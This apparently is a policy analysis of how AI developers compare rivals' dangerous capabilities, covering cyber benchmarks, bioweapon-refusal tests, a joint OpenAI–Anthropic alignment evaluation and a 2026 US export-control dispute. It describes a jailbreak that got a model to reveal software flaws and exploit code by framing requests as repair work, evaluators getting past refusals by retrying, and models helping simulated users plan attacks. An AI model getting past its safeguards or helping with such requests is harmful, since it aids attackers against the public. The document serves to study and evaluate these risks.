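Eight days before Anthropic's claim, OpenAI called GPT-5.5-Cyber the most capable single model for finding and patching flaws, and said it led on all the key cybersecurity benchmarks. But The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* shows a score for Mythos 5 on only one of the three benchmarks, CyberGym, where GPT-5.5-Cyber led by less than two points. On the other two, OpenAI showed only that the new model beat its own GPT-5.5.

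In UK AISI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the range The Last Ones, ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. This doesn't show that Anthropic's claim was wrong when it was made on 30 June. OpenAI had then been previewing Sol for only four days, to a small group of trusted partners, and didn't release it generally until 9 July, so Anthropic may have had no way to test it. The range also measures planning across a whole network attack, whereas Anthropic's claim was about finding and exploiting flaws, and both models came close to finishing it. But the July result does mean that nobody should have repeated the claim in August without checking it again.

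There was also little outside evidence on OpenAI's claims about Sol. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reported that METR's evaluation of how well the model could act on its own was inconclusive, and that the only other independent results came from SecureBio's biology tests.

### Meta's comparison with open models

Meta based its decision to release Code World Model, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that writes and reasons about code, partly on comparisons with other models. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta compared the model with two rivals' open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder from Alibaba and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, and with its own Llama 4 Maverick. Meta found that Code World Model consistently performed at or below their level in biology and chemistry, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of a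 catastrophe. The table shows four of the biology results, in per cent with 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 23.8 ± 6.2 | 27.3 ± 7.4 | 25.7 ± 8.0 | 40.7 ± 8.3 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 31.2 ± 7.8 | 39.4 ± 8.6 | 33.2 ± 8.7 | 48.1 ± 8.8 |
| BioLP-Bench (mistakes in protocols) | 17.7 ± 2.7 | 15.9 ± 2.6 | 12.5 ± 2.3 | 25.0 ± 3.1 |
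| BioProtocol Proxy, Meta's own test | 43.6 ± 4.7 | 46.0 ± 4.8 | 51.0 ± 4.7 | 50.3 ± 4.8 |

Meta's summary is not quite right about BioLP-Bench, where Code World Model clearly beat Qwen3-Coder. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this, because an attacker could choose gpt-oss-120b, which scored higher on all four tests.

Meta discloses much of what a reader needs to judge the comparison, including each model's settings and how often it refused. All the models had the same output limit of 65,536 tokens. On Meta's own biology tests, only gpt-oss-120b refused noticeably often, 3% to 4% of the time. For text-only biology questions, Meta removed Code World Model's usual system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) because the model seemed to do better without it. It ran the other models with their developers' recommended settings.

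Putting more effort into eliciting capabilities from a company's own model than from its rivals' models can make that model look more capable by comparison. This helps a company that claims its model is the most capable, but makes it harder for a company to show that its model is no more dangerous than others.

Meta did not try malicious fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains a model to remove its safeguards or improve its harmful skills, and this is the largest gap. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model this way, so the finding holds for such attackers only if retraining would help Code World Model no more than it would help the best of the others. Outsiders can check this because the weights of all four models are public. They can also repeat the public tests without any company's permission, but not Meta's private tests.

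### Amodei on DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. In a *ChinaTalk* interview dated 5 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about bioweapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks (Schneider, 2025). He said DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information".

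Amodei added that he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be within a year or so. He was criticizing DeepSeek's safeguards, not its model's capabilities. In the transcript ChinaTalk published, he gave no refusal rates and did not say how many questions Anthropic had asked. He also had a policy aim, since he spent much of the interview arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

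Seven months later, Anthropic gave some figures in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), in which its co-founder answered written questions from a congressional committee on the company's behalf. Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. R1-0528 refused four of them, and two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

These figures support a weaker claim than Amodei's. R1-0528 had some blocks, though the original R1 may have had none. The Claude models answered about half the questions, although the member of Congress who asked about the tests had said that models like Claude consistently refuse such requests. The 95% Wilson interval for the refusal rate is 7% to 36% for R1-0528 and 31% to 69% for the Claude model that refused 12 questions. DeepSeek's model was probably more permissive, but 24 questions are too few to say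 by how much. Clark did not publish the questions, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the public weights.

Clark also wrote that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create materially new risks to national security. Like OpenAI's concession about ExploitBench, this statement is more credible because it runs against the company's interest, since it weakens Anthropic's argument for export controls. He acknowledged that Anthropic knows less about national security than the government does, and asked Congress to strengthen CAISI so it could test foreign models.

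UK AISI later tested the safeguards of a newer DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, in cybersecurity. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The result is consistent with Amodei's complaint, but it can't confirm what he said about R1 and biological weapons because it concerns a different model and field.

### Claims of copying

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the same interview, Amodei discussed reports that DeepSeek had distilled one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it had evidence, but Amodei had not examined it closely and could not say whether the reports were accurate. He noted that distillation breaks developers' terms of service.

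Amodei suggested comparing many outputs from both models, because a distilled model tends to pick up the mannerisms of the original. He hoped somebody would turn this into a statistical test. Such a test would have to rule out innocent explanations. Two models may sound alike because their developers used similar training data, or because the second learned from web pages that contained the first one's answers. The accuser's access records could be better evidence, but outsiders usually can't see them.

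Copying a model's outputs also differs from reusing its weights. One question to Clark assumed that DeepSeek had adapted R1 from Meta's Llama models. Clark did not address this directly, but earlier in his answers he had written that R1 was built on DeepSeek's V3. When both models are open-weight, an outsider can look for reuse by comparing their parameters. Even proving that a model was copied would not show how dangerous the copy is, because the copy may lack some of the original's abilities or all of its safeguards.

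### Why a rival is hard to test

A company can usually test a competitor's closed model only through the customer interface, with the safeguards on. If it ran cyber tasks on Fable 5, the classifiers would send many of the requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and the company would partly be measuring the older model. Anthropic notifies users of the switch, so a careful tester could separate the results, but still would not learn what Fable 5 can do on those tasks. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic also weakened Fable 5's help with building technology that might compete with its own, so competitors' tests would understate that ability.

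Other models, such as Mythos 5, are open only to partners the developer has chosen. Terms of use can also forbid certain kinds of testing, or give the developer grounds to cut off access. Even with full access, a competitor has less practice than the developer at getting the best performance out of the model.

A company can avoid the access problem by using its rival's published scores, but those scores may not be comparable with its own. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest results, because its graders, data and policies change. Two companies' evaluations are likely to differ in even more ways.

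### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic removed some of these obstacles by agreeing to test each other's public models. Each company ran its own tests, and each relaxed some external safety filters on its models so the other could test them. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They shared their results with each other first to reduce misunderstandings, then published on the same day in August.

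*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the tests, which examined how the models tend to behave. An agent based on Claude Opus 4 played users in invented situations, starting from 250 prompts. Opus 4 then scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones, usually without being told which model had taken part.

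GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including plans for terrorist attacks, and usually a direct request was enough. Claude Opus 4 also helped with some harmful requests but resisted more, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious. Overall, Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be aligned as well as or better than its own models.

OpenAI (2025) tested whether models follow their developers' instructions over users', resist jailbreaks, invent facts or scheme against the people overseeing them. Anthropic's Claude models did best when developers' and users' instructions conflicted, but were weaker than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks. In one jailbreak scenario, they matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. On the tests for invented facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions.

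Both companies reported results that favoured the other, which makes deliberate bias less likely, but unintended bias was harder to avoid. OpenAI's testers had found some of their prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, then reused them on Claude. Claude's good results on those prompts may partly reflect that they targeted another model's weaknesses. Anthropic used a Claude model as the judge in its tests. If models have recognisable mannerisms, as Amodei said, a judge may favour answers like its own even when the models' names are hidden.

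Access was also incomplete. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the interface it required did not work well with Anthropic's tools. Anthropic also could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. It ran the Claude models without extended reasoning, whereas OpenAI usually turned it on. Both companies warned against precise comparisons. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time they published, so the results did not cover its newest model.

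Anthropic and OpenAI's tests of each other's models did not measure capabilities in cyberattacks or biology, so they can't support a ranking of dual-use capabilities. Rivals can test each other when both agree, but such agreements can be fragile. Anthropic withdrew the special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

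### Competitors' claims as leads

A regulator would still be wrong to ignore what companies say about their rivals. Competitors employ some of the few people who can test frontier models well, and they can afford a lot of computing power. They also have a motive to look for faults that the model's developer might prefer not to find.

Outside tests have roughly matched some of the figures companies publish about their rivals' models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic reported a score of 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, ran the test and got 60%. A change of harness can produce a much larger gap. On 63 tasks from the same benchmark, Li and colleagues found that Astra's success rate ranged from 49% to 60% across four harnesses. Anthropic therefore seems to have reported this score fairly. But coding tests seldom trigger safeguards,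 so the agreement is weak evidence of how accurately a company could measure a competitor's model on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

A regulator can use a rival's claim to decide what to test first. It can ask the company that made the claim for the prompts, settings and full transcripts, in confidence if they are hazardous, and have an independent evaluator repeat the test on the model version named in the claim and on other companies' models. Anthropic's claim about R1 would have been a good candidate because it pointed to a probable weakness in DeepSeek's safeguards, and an evaluator with the 24 questions could have rerun them on the public weights without DeepSeek's cooperation.

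## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Officials acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic responded that rival models, and weaker models of its own, could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June. Amazon does not appear to have published the report, so outsiders have to judge the dispute from the parties' statements.

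### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had by then spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

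The two sides disagree about whether the government had accepted the launch. Anthropic told officials the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company claimed that the government had approved the release. Officials complained that Anthropic had not waited for the clearinghouse planned under the president's executive order of 2 June, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, although the order made participation voluntary.

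Amazon's researchers found that Fable 5 would point out software flaws it was supposed to withhold if they presented the request as ordinary repair work. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the findings with the White House on Thursday 11 June. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told POLITICO that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). But Nolan (2026) wrote in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests for the White House or on its own initiative.

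By Friday morning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles were discussing the findings. Accounts of the next few hours conflict. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A senior White House official told POLITICO that officials had begged the company for hours to work with them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not agree to withdraw the model.

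The accounts also differ on whether Anthropic could have kept the models on sale by repairing the safeguards. Fortune (2026) described the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei refused to do either. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said that officials had asked only for withdrawal and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Most of these accounts come from people who spoke anonymously, and each favours the speaker's side.

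Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the company needed a licence to send either model to any other country or to give any foreign person access. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed available. Nolan called this the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

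Lutnick issued the order through an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the legal basis as novel and uncertain. Lutnick cited a rule on exports for military-intelligence use in a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners everywhere. For foreigners inside the United States, the rules control the "release" of technology, which may not cover using Fable 5 over the internet because users never receive its weights or source code. The department could answer that users might copy the model's abilities through distillation. These legal questions don't depend on how Fable 5 compares with its rivals. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

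### How the controls ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organisations on an approved list, including those organisations' foreign employees. Restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Lutnick reserved the right to change the approved list at any time.

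Anthropic could therefore offer Mythos 5, which lacks cyber safeguards, before Fable 5, the public version that has them. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use each model, because they could vet a short list of Mythos 5 customers but not everyone who might use Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

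Anthropic had also trained a new classifier. The company says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, attempts may not be independent because they may fail for the same reason, and Anthropic monitors Fable 5 for repeated attacks. The company did not report how well the classifier handles variations on the technique.

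Lutnick's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Officials may have believed that the new classifier removed a real danger, or they may have come to accept that the danger had been small and treated Anthropic's commitments as a way to end the dispute. The withdrawal therefore does not show which side was right on 12 June.

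### The government's evidence

The government's main evidence was the Amazon report. A White House official told POLITICO that officials had consulted the National Security Agency about the findings and felt they had "proof". One working example can prove that a method gets past a model's safeguards, but proving that it gives attackers a dangerous new ability also requires judging what the model produced and whether attackers could have obtained it elsewhere. POLITICO did not report which of these questions the agency examined, or whether its staff repeated the test.

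Sacks argued that a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. But the dispute was over whether this bypass gave anyone a cyberweapon. The boldest claim, which Fox Business attributed to administration officials, was that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

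Other reports support a weaker claim. Axios' sources said that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos and that the five other companies had called officials. The calls do not show that those companies had found the same workaround. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a second researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but concludes that no published research had reached the dangerous new capabilities that worried officials.

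Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's evaluation centre. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

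Officials had about a day between Jassy's warning and Lutnick's letter. They could have repeated a simple demonstration in that time, and the government had already tested Fable 5 before its release. But they would have struggled to test how well the technique worked on harder tasks and compare the results with those of several rival models.

The government may also have had a reason unrelated to Amazon. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group this was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. Anthropic replied that it bars use of its products from within China, and that the White House had not raised Chinese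 access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. The reply casts doubt on how large a part the suspicion played, but it is not a denial that a group had access.

Nolan's summary of the same report says the group was suspected of having already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. Albergotti had reported only suspected access to Mythos, the model Anthropic had supplied to selected partners since April. A group with stolen access to a partner's account would not need to get past Fable 5's safeguards, so access to Mythos, even if confirmed, would not show that anyone had misused the jailbreak.

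Lutnick did mention China in his letter. Reuters reported that he feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. That fear was about a future risk and does not confirm that anyone had gained access. But a concern about access would explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The Amazon report cannot explain this, because partners already used Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted and so had little use for a jailbreak.

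The administration also relied on a comparison between models. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This claim and Anthropic's could both be true, because the official was talking about the underlying model and Anthropic was talking about a single bypass.

### Anthropic's claims about rival models

On 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the technique had found a small number of minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It named only one rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and promised more details within 24 hours. Its 30 June post named eight models and described two separate results.

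| Model | Found the same flaws | Reproduced the exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | Not stated | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |

Five of these models are Anthropic's, two are OpenAI's and one is Moonshot's. Anthropic claimed that "many" less capable models could find the flaws, but that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. A small model such as Haiku 4.5 may therefore have been able to write the exploit without being able to find all the flaws. That would not be surprising if the testers had shown it where the flaw was, but Anthropic did not explain how it set up the test.

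Kimi K2.7 matters most for judging this order because its developer is Chinese. If the model could do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners would not have kept that ability from Chinese military intelligence.

Anthropic did not report how many times it ran each model or how often each one succeeded. It also left out the prompts, harness and token limits, and did not identify the flaws or explain how it decided that two demonstrations were the same. Readers therefore cannot repeat the test or judge how similar the models' performance was.

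A single success shows that GPT-5.5 can find a flaw, provided the tester did not give the answer away, but without success rates we cannot tell whether it would be as useful to an attacker as Fable 5. Suppose Fable 5 found a flaw in 90% of attempts and a rival in 10%. An attacker would need two attempts with Fable 5 and 29 with the rival to have at least a 95% chance of one or more successes (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95 for the rival). The extra attempts might cost little on short tasks like these.

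But the attacker would also have to recognise which attempt succeeded. They can test an exploit by running it, but a list of suspected flaws may consist mostly of false alarms. A model that marked every line of a program as suspicious would flag every flaw, but its output would be useless. Anthropic did not report how often each model raised a false alarm.

The choice of flaws may have made the task easier too. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon report, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Models may have learned about the catalogued flaws in training, and the planted flaws, though new to the models, may be simpler than those in real software. Results on either kind are weak evidence of how well the models find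 flaws that nobody knows about, which would be much more useful to an attacker.

No independent evaluator appears to have published a replication of Anthropic's test. OpenAI and Moonshot do not appear to have commented on the claims about their models, but their silence is weak evidence either way, because denying the claims would mean calling their own models weaker and confirming them might attract the same restrictions.

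Anthropic's claim is still plausible. GPT-5.5 had solved almost all of UK AISI's practitioner-level security puzzles, so it could probably find minor, known flaws. Anyone who had the Amazon report could also easily check the claim, because GPT-5.5 and the older Claude models were publicly available. Amazon and the government had the report and a reason to look closely, so a false claim could have embarrassed Anthropic during its negotiations. An outright falsehood is therefore unlikely, though the company could have exaggerated how easily the other models succeeded.

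### What the comparison would prove

If Anthropic was right, the Amazon report showed no marginal capability, because an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 to find the same flaws and produce the same exploit. This is a strong argument against treating the demonstration itself as a threat to national security.

However, the comparison would not show the technique's limits. The flaws were minor, so strong and weak models could all find them, just as many models score close to the maximum on an easy benchmark. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose" any capabilities unique to Mythos, but that claim covers only the tasks in the report. The technique might still expose such capabilities on harder tasks.

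An evaluator could have tested this by running ExploitBench, the benchmark of Chrome flaws, on Fable 5 with the bypass in place. A score near Opus 4.8's 40% would have meant the bypass gave attackers little more than a model already on sale. A score near Mythos 5's 78% would have supported the officials who believed the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities. Neither side appears to have published such a test.

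A comparison based on one report also would not rule out a different, wider jailbreak. UK AISI's testers had sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task, which is more worrying than a list of minor flaws. Anthropic thought somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. If so, the repair hardly changed what a user could obtain on the tasks in the Amazon report. It may still have been useful because it would stop people from using the technique on harder tasks, where Fable 5 is much more capable than Opus 4.8.

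Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the reported behaviour, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, according to its own figures. But it admitted that the new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, so she was right on the second point.

### Who had read the Amazon report

Amazon had a financial reason not to raise the alarm. It is Anthropic's largest investor and cloud host, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*, and its cloud division, AWS, was selling access to Fable 5 (AWS, 2026). Amazon's warning therefore deserves some extra weight, but it shows only that Amazon thought the findings were worth reporting, because Amazon may not have expected the government to respond by shutting down both models. Amazon also had a reason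 to be cautious, because customers might blame a cloud host for an attack carried out with a model it sells.

Amazon declined to describe its discussions with the government. Its cloud security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote about Fable 5's return in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. She said that Amazon's testers had helped improve the safeguards and that Fable 5 now offered stronger reasoning without giving adversaries significant new security capabilities. She did not describe the original report or say whether Anthropic's comparison with other models was accurate.

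Anthropic gave Moussouris the report and asked for her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it, and did not say in her post whether Anthropic had paid her. She is well qualified, as a co-author of the international standards for disclosing software flaws and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the report's contents.

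She also had a long-standing view on the policy. She had spent years helping to renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, to exempt defensive security work. The administration distrusted her for other reasons. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2026), citing Axios, reported that a source familiar with the administration's thinking said it saw her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics do not affect whether she described the tests correctly.

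Her account does not, however, confirm the central claim about rival models. She wrote that the Amazon researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, all Anthropic models, but gave no separate results for each. She also said that every capable model could do the same kind of work, but did not report testing any. The evidence that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find these particular flaws therefore comes only from Anthropic.

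Moussouris also denied that the researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, arguing that they had asked for ordinary defensive work. This is hard to accept, since Fable 5 refused their direct request and then answered it in another form. Anthropic's description of a minor jailbreak, which gets past the classifiers' safety margin but no further, fits the events better.

Other security experts supported Anthropic in an open letter on Sunday 14 June. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. More than 80 people had signed by the end of that day, and the number later passed 100. The signatories argued that GPT-5.5, Claude's Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi could review code for flaws in a similar way. Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read the Amazon report.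 The letter is therefore useful evidence of what experienced defenders thought current models could do, but it is not an independent assessment of the report. Many signatories also had a professional interest in regaining access to a useful tool.

The signatories described Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Anthropic wrote on 30 June that Mythos 5 did both better than any other model. ExploitBench supports Anthropic on exploiting flaws, since Mythos 5's average was more than twice GPT-5.5's. The signatories' view that the Amazon demonstration was routine can be right even if their view of the underlying model is wrong.

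Anthropic also wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published this view, so its methods and the date of its conclusion are not public. The endorsement would be striking, because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls and Kessler had named it as the source of such assessments. It would not contradict the Amazon report, because safeguards that resist most attacks can still fail against one.

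In March, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic was contesting the designation in court. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. Sacks said the earlier dispute had played no part in the order. The government could be right about the security flaw despite this dispute, but the dispute is a reason to make the technical basis of the order public.

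### What UK AISI's results could contribute

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview nearly tied in UK AISI's spring tests, which were the best independent evidence on whether a rival had caught up with Anthropic. The result weakens the official's claim that no other model had reached Mythos's level, if the official meant the version Anthropic announced in April.

The claim is not much weaker if the official meant Mythos 5, which UK AISI had not compared with GPT-5.5 in those tests. The ExploitBench scores that put Mythos 5 far ahead of GPT-5.5 come from Anthropic. The company had an interest in showing that its new model was the strongest, but during this dispute it also had an interest in showing that rivals were close.

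UK AISI's comparison measured how far two underlying models could get with an attack, while the dispute over Fable 5 was about what a user could get from a model whose safeguards were meant to stop such attacks. Even an exact tie between GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 would not show how much of Fable 5's ability the Amazon technique had made accessible.

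## Rules that judge a model by what others already offer

When Anthropic answered the June order by pointing to GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, it relied on a general rule: a government should restrict a model only for what it adds to the means attackers already have. The rule treats marginal capability as a difference between two probabilities:

marginal capability = P(attack succeeds with the new model) − P(attack succeeds without it)

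In the second term, which is the baseline, attackers may use anything else they can get. Two people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether to restrict a model if they have different baselines in mind.

One reason is that attackers have access to different models. Mythos 5 was available only to approved partners, so an ordinary criminal couldn't use it, but a spy with a partner's stolen password could have. A public model with safeguards belongs in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get past them, while an open-weight model belongs there fully and permanently. Attackers also differ in skill, so a model that explains how to adapt a published exploit may help a novice a great deal but add nothing for a professional.

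Cost is harder to account for, since almost everything is available at some price. Suppose a criminal can buy an exploit from a specialist for $50,000, and a new model writes a similar one for $100. The same money now buys 500 exploits, but under a rule based only on whether such exploits were already available, the model would add nothing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes cost into account. To decide which dangers to track, OpenAI asks whether existing tools could already produce the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

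The baseline also needs a date, because a model's marginal capability can fall to zero while the model itself stays the same.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale that rates jailbreaks largely by what they add to what is already available elsewhere. Anthropic worked on the draft with its Project Glasswing partners and hoped the scale would give developers and governments common terms for discussing jailbreaks. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

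| Axis | What the assessor asks | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have? | 4 for expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks and types of attack does it work? | 0 if it works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models does it take to get from the technique to a working attack? | Higher when the model does more of the work |
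| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Full score if it is public, 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. The assessor has to lower the capability gain score if the jailbreak produces many wrong answers that only an expert could pick out.

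The total gives a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include that nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, that it becomes worse when combined with others, and that it reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is unreliable.

This discretion is needed because adding the scores can rank jailbreaks oddly. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A public technique that is very broad and easy to use, but gives attackers only a small gain, would total 13 (1 + 4 + 4 + 4). A secret technique that produces expert-level attacks on a few targets, and is hard to use, would total 6 (4 + 1 + 1 + 0). The assessor could raise the second technique's level but not lower the first's. Anthropic does not say in the draft who the assessor should be, so a developer and a government could still score the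 same jailbreak differently.

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines three cases in which someone uses a jailbreak to make a model find it. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find the flaw, and both jailbreaks get a serious rating. The third is set today, when every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, although the model does the same thing in all three cases.

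The third rating is right about Log4Shell but may be wrong about the jailbreak. As with the Amazon report, a demonstration on a known flaw does not show what the technique can do on harder tasks. A zero ends the scoring before the assessor reaches the question about breadth, so they should try the jailbreak on harder tasks before giving one.

Anthropic uses the same reasoning to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It uses classifiers to try to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and regards searches for flaws those models can already find as low-risk. The boundary therefore moves whenever competitors' models improve, so Anthropic has to know what they can do. Most of the other restrictions don't depend on what competitors offer, including those meant to block ransomware, tools for evading detection and the automatic writing of exploits.

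### Clauses that depend on rivals

Company policies and the European Union's rules also make a model's treatment depend on other models. They differ in who judges the comparison and in what happens if the evidence is unclear.

| Rule | Who judges | What they must show | If they can't show it |
|---|---|---|---|
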